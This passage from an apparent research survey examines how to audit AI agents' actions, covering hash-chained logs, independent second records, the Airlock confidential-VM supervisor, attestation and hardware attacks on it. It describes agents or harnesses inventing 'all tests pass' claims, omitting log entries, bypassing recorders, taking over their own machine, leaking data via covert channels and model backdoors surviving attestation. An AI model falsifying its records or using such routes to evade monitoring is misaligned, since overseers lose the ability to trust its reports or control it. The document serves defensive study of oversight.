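The program that checks the log must also be correct. CATP can issue a signed receipt that repeats details of a log entry, such as the decision and the time. Zhou used a valid key to sign receipts that contradicted their entries. The checker caught a wrong policy and a wrong action, but it accepted five other contradictions, including a wrong decision and a wrong time, because it did not compare those details with the entry. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the checker rejected all five. Making these receipts requires a signing key, which an audited company has.

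A log can also lose information before the recorder computes any hash. CATP translates each tool call into a standard form, and for Codex it joins a command's arguments with spaces. A command with the single argument "a b" and one with the two arguments "a" and "b" then look the same in the log, and no signature can restore the difference. In Zhou's example, the first command prints "a b" and the second prints "ab". Zhou used artificial inputs and did not show that Codex currently produces such a pair.

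### Several writers at once

A log can lose entries even when nobody attacks it and every trusted part is honest. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a system in which different components propose, approve, carry out and review an agent's actions, with a shared log. When the actions ran one after another, every step had its entries. When several processes wrote at the same time, entries went missing:

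| Processes writing at once | Entries lost at first | Entries lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

Another 12 lines were damaged, and the software that reads the log skips damaged lines without warning. To fix this, Jing made each process lock the file, write its entry in one piece and sync it to disk. No entries were lost in five repetitions at each setting, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

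The percentages come from one Windows 11 machine, and the article doesn't say how many writes they are based on. They are good evidence that an unlocked log can lose a large share of its entries, but they are not a reliable estimate of how many another system would lose.

A hash chain might not reveal such a loss. Suppose two processes read h₃ as the latest hash, and each computes an entry 4 from it. If one entry overwrites the other, the chain is still valid but is missing one action. If both entries survive, h₃ has two successors, and the check fails although nobody tampered with the log. The recorder must therefore let only one process add an entry at a time. CATP does this with a lock, and in Zhou's test 20 simultaneous tool calls produced a single chain with all 20 entries.

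### Events that never reach the recorder

Locking protects only the entries that some process tries to write. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their design. If an action bypasses the program that passes tool calls to the recorder, the log has no entry for it and no gap to show that one is missing. The links between batches reveal when a whole batch is missing, but not when the recorder left an event out of a batch.

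They suggest running that program on hardware that can prove which software it started with. This would make a bypass harder, but they have not built it. Checking the chain also can't detect entries that the recorder gets wrong, because the chain protects false entries from later changes just as it protects true ones. The log that lacks the script's payment of invoice 119 would also have valid links, valid signatures and a matching anchor.

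## Can an auditor find out what a record's own writer left out or made up?

An auditor who has only the agent's log can't discover the payment of invoice 119, no matter how carefully she checks the log. Zhao proves this for a broad class of claims, and we can also tell from the proof which additional records would help.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao first asks the company to make its claim precise enough to check. The claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who wrote each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails at this first step because it specifies none of these.

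An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action in scope met a policy. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied. It is contradicted if the records establish that the agent took an action in scope that broke the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log, may sign it, and may omit actions but never invents any. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't change those records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

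Suppose the invoice company claims that a manager approved every payment in March, and the auditor has only the agent's log. Two histories fit that log:

- In history w₁, the agent paid invoices 118 and 120, both with approval.
- In history w₂, the agent also paid invoice 119 through its script, without approval, and the recorder wrote no entry for it.

Let R(w) be the records that history w leaves behind, and f the auditor's rule. Then

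R(w₁) = R(w₂), so f(R(w₁)) = f(R(w₂))

The verdict "supported" would be wrong for w₂, and "contradicted" would be wrong for w₁. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable" for both.

The same construction works for any log. Suppose the claim is true in one history, and a second history differs only by one added action that breaks the policy and is left out of the log. The claim is false in the second history, but the log is the same. If such an action could also have escaped every independent record, no sound rule can ever return "supported". Signatures, a hash chain and even an anchor held by the auditor make no difference, because they cover the entries that the company submitted, which are identical in both histories.

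Refuting the claim takes much less evidence. Suppose a server outside the agent team's control stores the managers' approvals and has a complete list for March. If the agent's log contains a payment of invoice 120 and the server has no approval for it, then every history that fits these records includes an unapproved payment, and the claim is false no matter how many other entries are missing from the log. The list of approvals must be complete because otherwise a manager may have approved the payment and the server may have lost the approval.

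The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is doubtful for AI agents, since OpenAI's agents put false entries into their transcripts. Without this assumption, the auditor still cannot conclude "supported", because both histories remain possible. Refuting a claim becomes harder, because an entry in the agent's own log no longer proves that the payment took place, so the auditor needs an independent record of the payment as well as the complete list of approvals.

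### Three log entries and four emails

Zhao applies the method to the invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. Under the firm's policy, a person must approve a grant before the agent sends any external email with an attachment. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. The firm claims that all external emails with attachments in March met the policy.

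For one email, all the records agree. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered a file with the same hash to the same recipient. This email complied, but proving the whole claim would require the same evidence for every other delivery.

The email with a chat confirmation but no grant contradicts the claim if the server's log is complete. For another email, the agent's entry names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao leaves this email undecided because a grant may have existed. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate fault, not as a breach of the email policy.

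In the last example, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It lists three emails, but the gateway's log lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its recorder does not cover, or the recorder may have dropped the entry. A person may instead have sent it from the same account, in which case the email is outside the claim. The server has no grant for the fourth email, so the claim is false if the agent sent it, but the gateway did not record who the sender was.

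The auditor knows to investigate the fourth email only because the gateway logged it. The agent's log lists the other three and shows no sign of a gap. The firm should now have the gateway record which program sends each message. The auditor should also look for emails in the agent's log that the gateway never delivered, because they may be made up.

Whether a gateway is independent depends on who is being audited. In Zhao's example, the firm's IT department supplies the gateway's log and its identity team supplies the server's. That may be enough for the firm to check the team that runs the agent. But when a regulator audits the firm, all three logs belong to the audited party, so the proof about one log applies to all three together.

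Even a complete set of records cannot show what a person understood when approving a grant. Zhao accepts this limit and has not yet tested the method in an audit.

### Sixteen frameworks without an independent record

An email leaves a trace at the gateway, but for many of an agent's actions, only the harness keeps a record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind. The other three kept a log to which the harness only added entries, and one of these logs had a checksum that the harness computed itself.

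A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no record that could be checked independently. People re-checked a sample of verdicts, but it did not include these. The survey covers only frameworks with public source code, which excludes Claude Code.

Dai and colleagues then tested whether a hash chain would reveal a false record. They added a hash chain to aider, a harness for programming agents, and modified aider to falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the model. In another 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, claiming that every test had passed. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

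They also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records, across 19 of the runs.

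SWE-agent had refused 35 of the 37 calls, so in those cases the records omit an attempt but no effect. PunkGo's log has the same weakness. Such omissions were uncommon outside SWE-agent. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader, and nearly all of the 33 were SWE-agent's.

### What readers notice

A careful reader might still notice inconsistencies in a false record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses (aider, SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, cline and opencode) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks use small programs to recreate failures from real products, and six come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in published software. Each harness attempted each task twice, for at most seven minutes, using Claude Sonnet 5.

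From these 140 runs, the researchers made 115 pairs, each with an original record and a copy in which they had removed one entry, changed one, or added one for something that never happened. The alterations had to be subtle enough that a strong model shown both versions side by side did no better than chance at picking the altered one, which took five rounds of repairs. The readers then judged one version at a time, without knowing which it was.

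| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught more alterations than Claude Sonnet 5 but wrongly flagged about two in five clean records, so Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall. Even its warnings would be of little use where falsification is rare. If one record in a hundred were false, then among 10,000 records Claude Sonnet 5 would correctly flag 49 of the 100 false ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be right.

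When the models could read the records, they correctly named the fault in the software in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the finished code. But each model overestimated the share of its evidence that rested on something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. A convincing account of what an agent did can therefore rest largely on the agent's own statements.

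Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether aider's records were faithful, it rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. It rejected all 14 records with the invented sentence about passing tests, which contained no test output to support it. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence as the agent's report all 14 times. An auditor who asks a model to summarise a log may therefore get the falsehood back without a warning.

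### A second record of the same run

Dai and colleagues propose a second writer, a set of programs outside the harness that keep their own record of the run, called a ledger. Whatever a harness puts in its own log, it has to call the model, and it has to start processes and change files to do any work. In the second writer, a proxy logs every request to the model and every reply, and another program logs process starts and file changes.

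The auditor then splits both accounts into units. A unit is one piece of the model's text, the arguments of one tool call, or the output of one tool. Let L be the set of units in the ledger and R the set in the harness's record. The two comparisons are

omitted units = L \ R

invented or changed units = R \ L

where L \ R means everything in L that is missing from R. The false sentence about passing tests, for example, is in R but not in L, because the model never sent it. Dai and colleagues call the second comparison the reverse check. On the 28 deliberately false aider records, the two comparisons found every omission and every invention.

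A harness also writes legitimate text that the model never sent, such as error messages. The comparison therefore needs a short list of exemptions, as well as a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting each record format into units.

The rest of the mechanism is about 230 lines of code. Its trusted base is much larger, because it also depends on a database, the operating system and the sandbox that stops the harness from bypassing the proxy. But an auditor no longer has to trust the agent or its harness to conclude that the record matches what passed between the harness and the model.

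### How well the comparison worked

An auditor has to apply rules that existed before the record arrived, so Dai and colleagues fixed their rules and exemptions before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. They later ran the other two under the same rules. In an earlier test on runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, however, they added some exemptions after reading the records.

| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
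|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, the other two harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the exemptions named beforehand, 1 of 115 with all of them |

Most of the 37 false alarms had the same harmless cause. The harness had recorded the run's last tool output but never sent it back to the model, so the ledger of model traffic did not contain it. Exempting such outputs is reasonable, but exempting false alarms after seeing them can make any check look accurate, so the GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence.

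If the 84 records were independent, finding zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, at 95% confidence. They weren't fully independent, because each harness did each task twice. The rules flagged every clean record that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different task, so they weren't too loose to raise an alarm.

The search for omissions reported missing units in 15 of the 84 clean records. These reports were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped the calls. The 52 in the second row includes five omissions that the planned scoring program missed because it could not properly read opencode's exported database. The researchers found these five by decoding the export afterwards.

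They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed the check. The other 35 repeated something the model had written during the run, and all passed, because the check only tests whether the ledger contains the text. A harness could therefore pass the check by repeating an earlier, truthful "all tests pass" after a later test had failed.

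A stricter version of the check lets each unit in the ledger account for only one unit in the record, except for repeated tool outputs. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, including 19 that reused genuine text. But it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from cline, one of the five harnesses.

### When both accounts contain the same falsehood

The ledger of model traffic shows what the model received, which may be false. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent so that it changed a failing test's output to a pass before the output reached either the model or the record. The false result then appeared in both the record and the ledger, so comparing them did not reveal the change.

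The process log exposed the change because it contained each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. Eleven of the 14 runs had a failing test whose result could be falsified. The exit codes revealed all 11 falsifications and raised no alarm on 14 unmodified runs.

An exit code can show that a test program failed, but not what it printed. Suppose a script calculates an invoice total and exits normally, and the harness changes the total in the run's last output. The model never receives that output, so neither part of the ledger contradicts the false figure. A script that sends a payment may also exit normally even if the bank later rejects it, so the company needs evidence from the bank as well.

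Dai and colleagues assume that the operator who runs the sandbox is honest. A dishonest operator could falsify both the ledger and the record. The operator can't change the model provider's own copy of each call, so that copy can be used to check the ledger. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs in the main test, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls. Every copy matched the ledger exactly and led to the same findings.

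This check has gaps. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The researchers looked up each copy by the call's identifier, so an operator who deleted a call and its identifier would leave nothing to look up, unless the provider could list every call on the account. The provider also has no record of processes or files, and a company that runs its own model has no outside provider.

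All the experiments used short programming tasks and a single operator. An agent that works for days and hands tasks to other agents would have many more boundaries to record, and nobody has shown that the comparison works as well there.

Checking one party's record against another's is older than AI agents. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust each other. The system keeps a secure record of the messages that each computer sends and receives. If a correctly working computer observes the effects of a fault, the system is guaranteed to eventually detect the fault and prove which computer was responsible. A correctly working computer can always defend itself against a false accusation. Dai and colleagues cite *PeerReview* and *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen and others, 2010)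 as earlier systems in which each party keeps its own record.

The invented firm's mail gateway provides only part of what *PeerReview* guarantees, because it observed the fourth email but could not prove that the agent had sent it. Even *PeerReview* guarantees nothing about a fault whose effects no correct computer observes.

### Logging every action before it happens

Another approach, which Commey's broker also takes, is to make every action pass through the recorder. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against what the user has delegated and against the agent's earlier actions. For instance, it can block an external email after the agent has read a confidential document. The gateway stores evidence of every permitted action before the action runs, and blocks the action if it can't reach the evidence store. Muruaga concludes that the audit trail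 is complete because every executed action has evidence.

The conclusion holds only for actions that pass through the gateway. Muruaga assumes that every tool call does, and counts the gateway and the evidence store as trusted. If both work, and the agent can affect things outside only through the gateway, then every executed action has an entry.

The condition about other routes is a claim about containment. It depends on the sandbox, network settings and credential protection, none of which is on Muruaga's list of trusted components. In Commey's tests, all ten attempts to bypass the broker succeeded without the sandbox.

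Muruaga's tests could not have revealed a bypass of the gateway, because every attack in these 609 cases went through it. To simulate a compromised model, the test program inserted the attacker's tool call into the sequence of calls that the gateway checks. In a separate test, the evidence store was unavailable and the gateway refused the action, as intended. The reported delay was at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of checks, but this excludes the time to write to the store.

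Muruaga also states that nobody can alter or remove an entry undetected, but acknowledges that the hash chain alone does not show when the end of the record is missing.

Even so, such a gateway gives an auditor more than a log in the harness does. If the gateway is the agent's only route to the outside, its log includes everything the agent did there, and nobody has to trust the model or the harness. If somebody other than the agent's own team runs the gateway, it can also serve as the second writer.

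### What Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." over their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include screening job applicants. For products under the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

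As Zhao points out, the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them. A log that only the harness writes could apparently satisfy the quoted wording, but it can never support the claim that every action complied.

Technical standards could be more specific, but at the end of September 2026 the European standard on AI logging was still awaiting approval. A draft internet standard for agents' identities and permissions requires tamper-evident audit records, but Zhao notes that the required fields include the requested action and not details such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields couldn't tell whether an approval covered the email that the agent sent.

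*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes agent developers responsible for building logs that capture tool calls, parameters and outcomes. The organisations that deploy agents are responsible for configuring tamper-evidence and protecting the logs. An auditor may later have to check the conduct of both groups.

Zhao proposes that standards call for every deployment to have a named second writer for each kind of consequential action, and for routine comparison of the two records. For the invoice company's payments, the second writer could be the connector, if the finance department ran it and the agent's team could not change its log. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields needed for the verdict. Dai and colleagues, by contrast, built a ledger that contains every request to the model and every reply, so at the invoice company it would also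 store any confidential contract the agent had read.

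## How far can separate hardware-protected machines reduce what must be trusted?

Whoever controls the operating system under a second writer can normally change what the writer records. Kairos and Commey's broker have the same weakness, because both trust the host they run on. Processor makers now offer hardware that protects a virtual machine from its own host.

### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

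The hypervisor of an ordinary virtual machine can read and change all of that machine's memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine, and the memory controller encrypts data with that key before the data leaves the chip. The hypervisor never has the key, so it can read only encrypted data.

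With encryption alone, the hypervisor could still tamper with memory, because it controls where each page goes in physical memory. It could restore an old encrypted page in which invoice 118 was still unpaid, and the agent might pay it twice. AMD's processors therefore check memory accesses against a table that records which machine owns each page. The hypervisor can still stop the virtual machine at any time.

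Attestation lets a remote user check which software such a machine started with. When the machine starts, the security processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the machine's initial contents. The user sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The security processor then signs a report containing the number and the measurement, with a key derived from values burned into the chip at the factory. If the signature is valid under AMD's certificates and the measurement matches the expected software, the user can send secrets to the machine.

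Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, list what a customer still has to trust. AMD must have made the chip honestly, kept its keys safe and written secure firmware. The software inside the virtual machine must be sound. Whoever houses the computer must not physically attack the hardware. In a cloud, that is usually the company that runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust the company's staff not to open the server, even though she doesn't trust its software.

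### Airlock's two machines

Running a whole agent system in one confidential virtual machine would keep the host out, but an agent that took over the machine's operating system could still change the monitor and the log. Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft therefore built Airlock from two confidential virtual machines on one host. The agent machine holds the agent, its harness and its tools. The supervising machine holds the policies, the credentials, the log and the supervisor, a program that decides on each network connection.

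Airlock uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) isolates protected machines from each other. It also uses the communication rules of *Sharing is caring* (2026), a design for protected machines that distrust each other. Each machine gives the RMM a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. If the policies agree, the RMM gives these two machines an area of memory that only they can access and prevents the agent machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither machine can change its policy afterwards, and attestation reports include the policies.

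The machines exchange data through this memory, but each must also alert the other when new data is waiting. These alerts would normally pass through the host, so Abdollahi and colleagues changed the RMM to deliver them directly.

Suppose the invoice agent tries to connect to the payment connector to pay invoice 118. A small program in the agent machine passes the attempt to the supervisor through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the policy. The supervising machine opens the connection once the log has an anchored entry for it. The agent has only a fake credential for the connector, which the supervisor replaces with the real one. A file server in the supervising machine handles requests for files and consults a policy engine before serving them.

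### What must still be trusted

For the claim that every network connection follows the policy and has a log entry, the table compares the invoice system as first described, with its recorder in the harness, with the same agent in Airlock.

| Component | Original invoice system | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and firmware | Trusted | Trusted, including the RMM and Airlock's changes to it |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | Trusted | Not trusted |
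| Agent machine's operating system, harness and model | Trusted, because the recorder runs there | Not trusted |
| Monitor, policy and recorder | Trusted | Trusted, in the supervising machine |
| Supervising machine's Linux kernel | Does not exist | Trusted |
| Programs that serve the agent's network and file requests | Trusted | Trusted, in the supervising machine |
| People who set the policy | Trusted | Trusted, along with whoever checks the attestation |

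Abdollahi and colleagues report writing about 12,600 lines of code, of which 629 are in the RMM and about 8,800 in programs in the supervising machine. They do not give the size of the whole trusted base, but the code they built on is far larger. For Arm's architecture, *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) lists 33,000 for the RMM, half a million for the firmware beneath it and at least 26 million for the operating system in a protected machine, presumably all in lines of code.

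Airlock therefore does little to reduce the number of trusted lines of code, because it replaces one trusted Linux kernel with another. As with a Firecracker microVM, the benefit is that the agent can reach less of the kernel. The agent reaches the supervising machine only through one socket device and one file-system device. But by default, the supervising machine's kernel processes the socket data itself, because that was faster than leaving it to an ordinary program. A flaw in that part of the kernel could give the agent control of the whole supervising machine.

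### If the agent takes over its own machine

An agent that controls its machine's kernel can send any data to the supervising machine. But if the supervising machine handles that data correctly, the agent cannot reach an unlisted address, read the stored credentials or change the log. The supervising machine also accepts no incoming connections from the agent's machine, so the agent cannot log in to it by pretending to be another component.

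File rules are weaker in this case. The policy engine applies different rules to different users of the agent machine, but it relies on that machine's kernel to identify the user behind each request. A compromised kernel could misreport the agent's request as coming from an administrator's process. The agent would then apparently get whatever wider access Airlock gives administrators of the agent machine, but it still could not reach files outside the folder that the file server exports.

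Credentials can also leak through a permitted service. If a website repeats a request's headers in its reply, the agent may read the real credential there. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials that are useless without a secret key, which would stay in the supervising machine.

### If the host is hostile

The host cannot read or change messages between the two machines, or impersonate either one. It can still delay or stop either machine, because it allocates their processor time and memory.

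Arm's protection covers memory but not the disk, so a hostile host could restore an old copy of the stored files. Abdollahi and colleagues therefore combined Airlock with ShieldFS, an encrypted file system that detects such rollbacks. On their test board, in a single protected machine without Airlock, ShieldFS cut the speed of large direct reads from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. They attribute the slowdown to the board's processor, which has no encryption hardware.

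If the agent and the host work together, they can also leak data through covert channels. The agent machine still needs the host to handle some accesses to its device settings, and the agent can encode data in the values or timing of those accesses. The host could then send the data anywhere, since it doesn't need the supervisor to reach the internet. Airlock makes such leaks harder but doesn't claim to stop them. It does keep the credentials out of the agent machine, so the agent can't leak them.

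Keeping the host out of a protected machine also keeps out the security software that a company runs on the host. *RealmEye* (2026) notes that Arm's interface between the host and the RMM provides no way to monitor a protected machine while it runs. The company's security staff would therefore have to rely on the supervising machine's reports about the agent.

### If the supervising machine falls

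An intruder who controls the supervising machine can stop enforcing the policies, read the credentials and write false log entries. The only remaining guarantee is that nobody can change the entries Airlock anchored before the break-in.

Airlock anchors its log in Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Every two seconds by default, the audit service computes a Merkle root of its latest records and sends it to the ledger, along with as many of those records as fit into 8 kibibytes. For a new HTTPS connection, the audit service sends the root and records immediately, and the connection opens only after the ledger has accepted the entry. File accesses, unencrypted web requests and DNS lookups proceed without waiting for the ledger.

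The intruder can therefore delete the last few seconds of those three kinds of record. The intruder can also delete the local copies of records of any age that did not fit into an entry. The ledger would still have their count and the root, but nobody could recover their contents. An agent that expected to break in could first create so many files that the records of its next file operations no longer fit.

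The intruder also gains the key that signs new entries. It can't rewrite old entries, but nothing in the ledger marks where the trustworthy ones end, so an investigator has to date the break-in from other evidence. Airlock writes an entry every ten seconds even when the agent is idle, so a gap would show that logging had stopped, but an intruder could keep sending those entries.

Before any break-in, the log has an advantage over a company's own signed log because an outside auditor can check which software wrote the entries. When the supervising machine starts, it puts the hash of its key's certificate into its attestation report and makes that report the first record. If a company replaced the recorder with one that left out payments, the measurement in the report would change.

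The records contain less than an auditor of the invoice company would want. They show that the agent connected to the payment connector, but not how much it paid, and a single connection can carry several payments. Airlock records each file creation, renaming and deletion, but combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record.

### What the tests measured

No processor with Arm's new protection was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built Airlock, so they used an emulator to check that it worked and measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. The board runs *OpenCCA* (2025), a research framework that imitates the protected environment inside the ordinary one. The board lacks the hardware checks that would keep the host out, so the speeds are approximations and the tests provide no evidence about the protection itself. The evaluation includes no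 attacks, so the security claims rest on the designers' reasoning.

Across 50,000 round trips between the two machines, an alert and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed them. Socket throughput between the machines was 51% to 70% lower than between two programs in the same virtual machine. The slowest result was 4.1 gigabits per second, more than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card can carry. Most file operations were at most 14% slower, but small writes took 2.5 times as long when they had to reach the disk immediately.

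These delays add little time to a whole task. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 tasks six times each. They did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. The average task took 85.7 seconds in a single protected machine and 91.4 seconds in Airlock. With the anchored log, it took 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new HTTPS connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger.

### Attesting the model as well

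Airlock's attestation covers the software that confines the agent, but not a language model the agent uses over the internet. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that also runs the model. Omega puts many agents into one AMD confidential virtual machine and connects that machine to an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, which also protects its own memory and can attest its state.

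For each task, Omega gives the user a report that covers the agent's program, the model, any adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model), the policies, the user's input and the output. A company could use the report to check that a cloud provider had not substituted a cheaper model. Measuring everything for each task would be slow, since the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6. Omega therefore reuses these measurements and measures only the input and output each time, which takes about 0.2 seconds.

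Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that an attacker who controls the network cannot make a user accept a false result. The proof assumes that the hardware's reports are genuine. Omega's trusted base consists of the protected hardware and the software that runs and supervises the agents. Omega treats agents and models as untrusted until it has measured them, and afterwards assumes they behave according to their measurements.

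This assumption is too generous for a language model. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as the defence against a model with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger). Attestation would reveal that somebody had replaced the expected model with a tampered one, but if the provider had built the backdoor into the expected model, the hash would match and attestation would not detect the backdoor.

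Omega also separates the agents from their supervisor differently, by running both in one virtual machine where the processor is meant to enforce three privilege levels, with the agents at the lowest. Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype that doesn't yet include this separation or the measured start-up on which the attestation depends. Their policies stopped every attack in a benchmark where at least 90% had succeeded without them, but they had written the policies for those attacks, and stopping one type of attack required the user to confirm each transfer. The tests don't show whether an agent that took over its own process could reach the policy engine.

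### Objections to attestation

Attestation describes a machine at the moment it started. Asad and colleagues point out that if the machine's software has a backdoor, the report will accurately give the hash of the backdoored software. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) similarly write in *AI Identity* that credentials that depend on attestation prove that a trusted process is running, but not what it will do next.

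Abdollahi and colleagues agree that attestation does not prove that an agent is honest or that its software is uncompromised. Airlock doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, because the RMM's restrictions remain in force whatever the agent machine does later. This works for the agent machine but not for the supervising machine, whose measurement would stay the same if somebody broke into it an hour after it started.

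Attestation may also fail to show which machine is answering. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. An attacker can let a user check a genuine machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A company that sent its bank credentials over a diverted connection could be giving them to the attacker.

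The user also depends heavily on one chip maker. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that customers exchange "trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", but argue that this leaves much less to attack than a whole cloud system. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) adds that forging an attestation takes cutting-edge expertise in hardware security. Discovering an attack does take that expertise, but reusing it takes less once the discoverers publish their code.

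### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers broke several of these protections in 2025 and 2026, in some cases with attacks that need physical access. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes TEE.fail, which defeated the latest protections of three chip makers with a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also had to control the operating system. DDRop, from September 2026, uses a similar device that costs less than 200 dollars and makes the processor accept outdated memory contents as current. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the attack gave researchers full control of protected machines on Intel's hardware and let them forge attestations, but had a more limited effect on AMD's. A simple software patch cannot fix the weakness, and the researchers have released the device's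 design.

Other attacks need only control of the host's software, which is exactly what confidential virtual machines are supposed to withstand:

- StackWarp let a malicious host run its own code inside a protected machine on AMD processors. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD rated the flaw as medium severity and began releasing fixes in July 2025.
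- Fabricked let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations, with a success rate of 100%. AMD has issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a later attack with similar results through the same part of the chip.
- *SKYFALL* recovers data that a protected machine leaves in the processor's cache.
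- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret from which an older generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys. The factory burns this secret into the chip, so an update can't replace it.

None of these attacks targeted Arm's architecture. This is only weak evidence in Airlock's favour, because researchers could not yet buy a processor with that architecture.

Intel and AMD respond to the physical attacks by saying that their products were never meant to resist someone with access to the hardware. Asad and colleagues say the attacks confirm that designers were right to exclude physical attacks from the threats they defend against, and add that AMD's firmware now checks for one kind at startup. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude physical attacks, along with any failure of the processor or its firmware.

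Whether the exclusion is acceptable depends on the adversary. A rogue agent needs a person's help to install a device in a server. But if a regulator is auditing a company that owns its servers, the company's staff can open them at any time. If they could forge an attestation, the regulator would lose Airlock's main advantage, because the company could run a dishonest recorder and report the measurement of an honest one.

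A rough calculation shows how much imperfect hardware is worth in each case. Let s be the chance that an adversary breaks into the monitor directly, h the chance that it controls the host, and c the chance that it can then defeat the hardware protection. If these are independent, the chance that the monitor falls is

1 − (1 − s)(1 − h) on an ordinary host, and 1 − (1 − s)(1 − hc) in Airlock.

Suppose, using invented values, that s is 0.1, h is 0.2 and c is 0.3 for a rogue agent. The chance of failure is then 0.28 on an ordinary host and 0.15 in Airlock. Perfect hardware would lower it only to 0.10, because the agent could still attack the supervising machine through the two devices. If the adversary is the company that owns the host, h is 1. An ordinary host then offers no protection, while Airlock's chance of failure is 0.37 with the same c. That chance is higher if the company is willing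 to open the server.

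## Does the record show what happened in the outside system?

Protecting a recorder from tampering does not expand what it can observe. Even Airlock's log can't show whether the bank moved the money, because no part of Airlock observes the bank. A company that claims its log is a true list of payments needs evidence from later in the payment process.

### Six points on the way to the supplier

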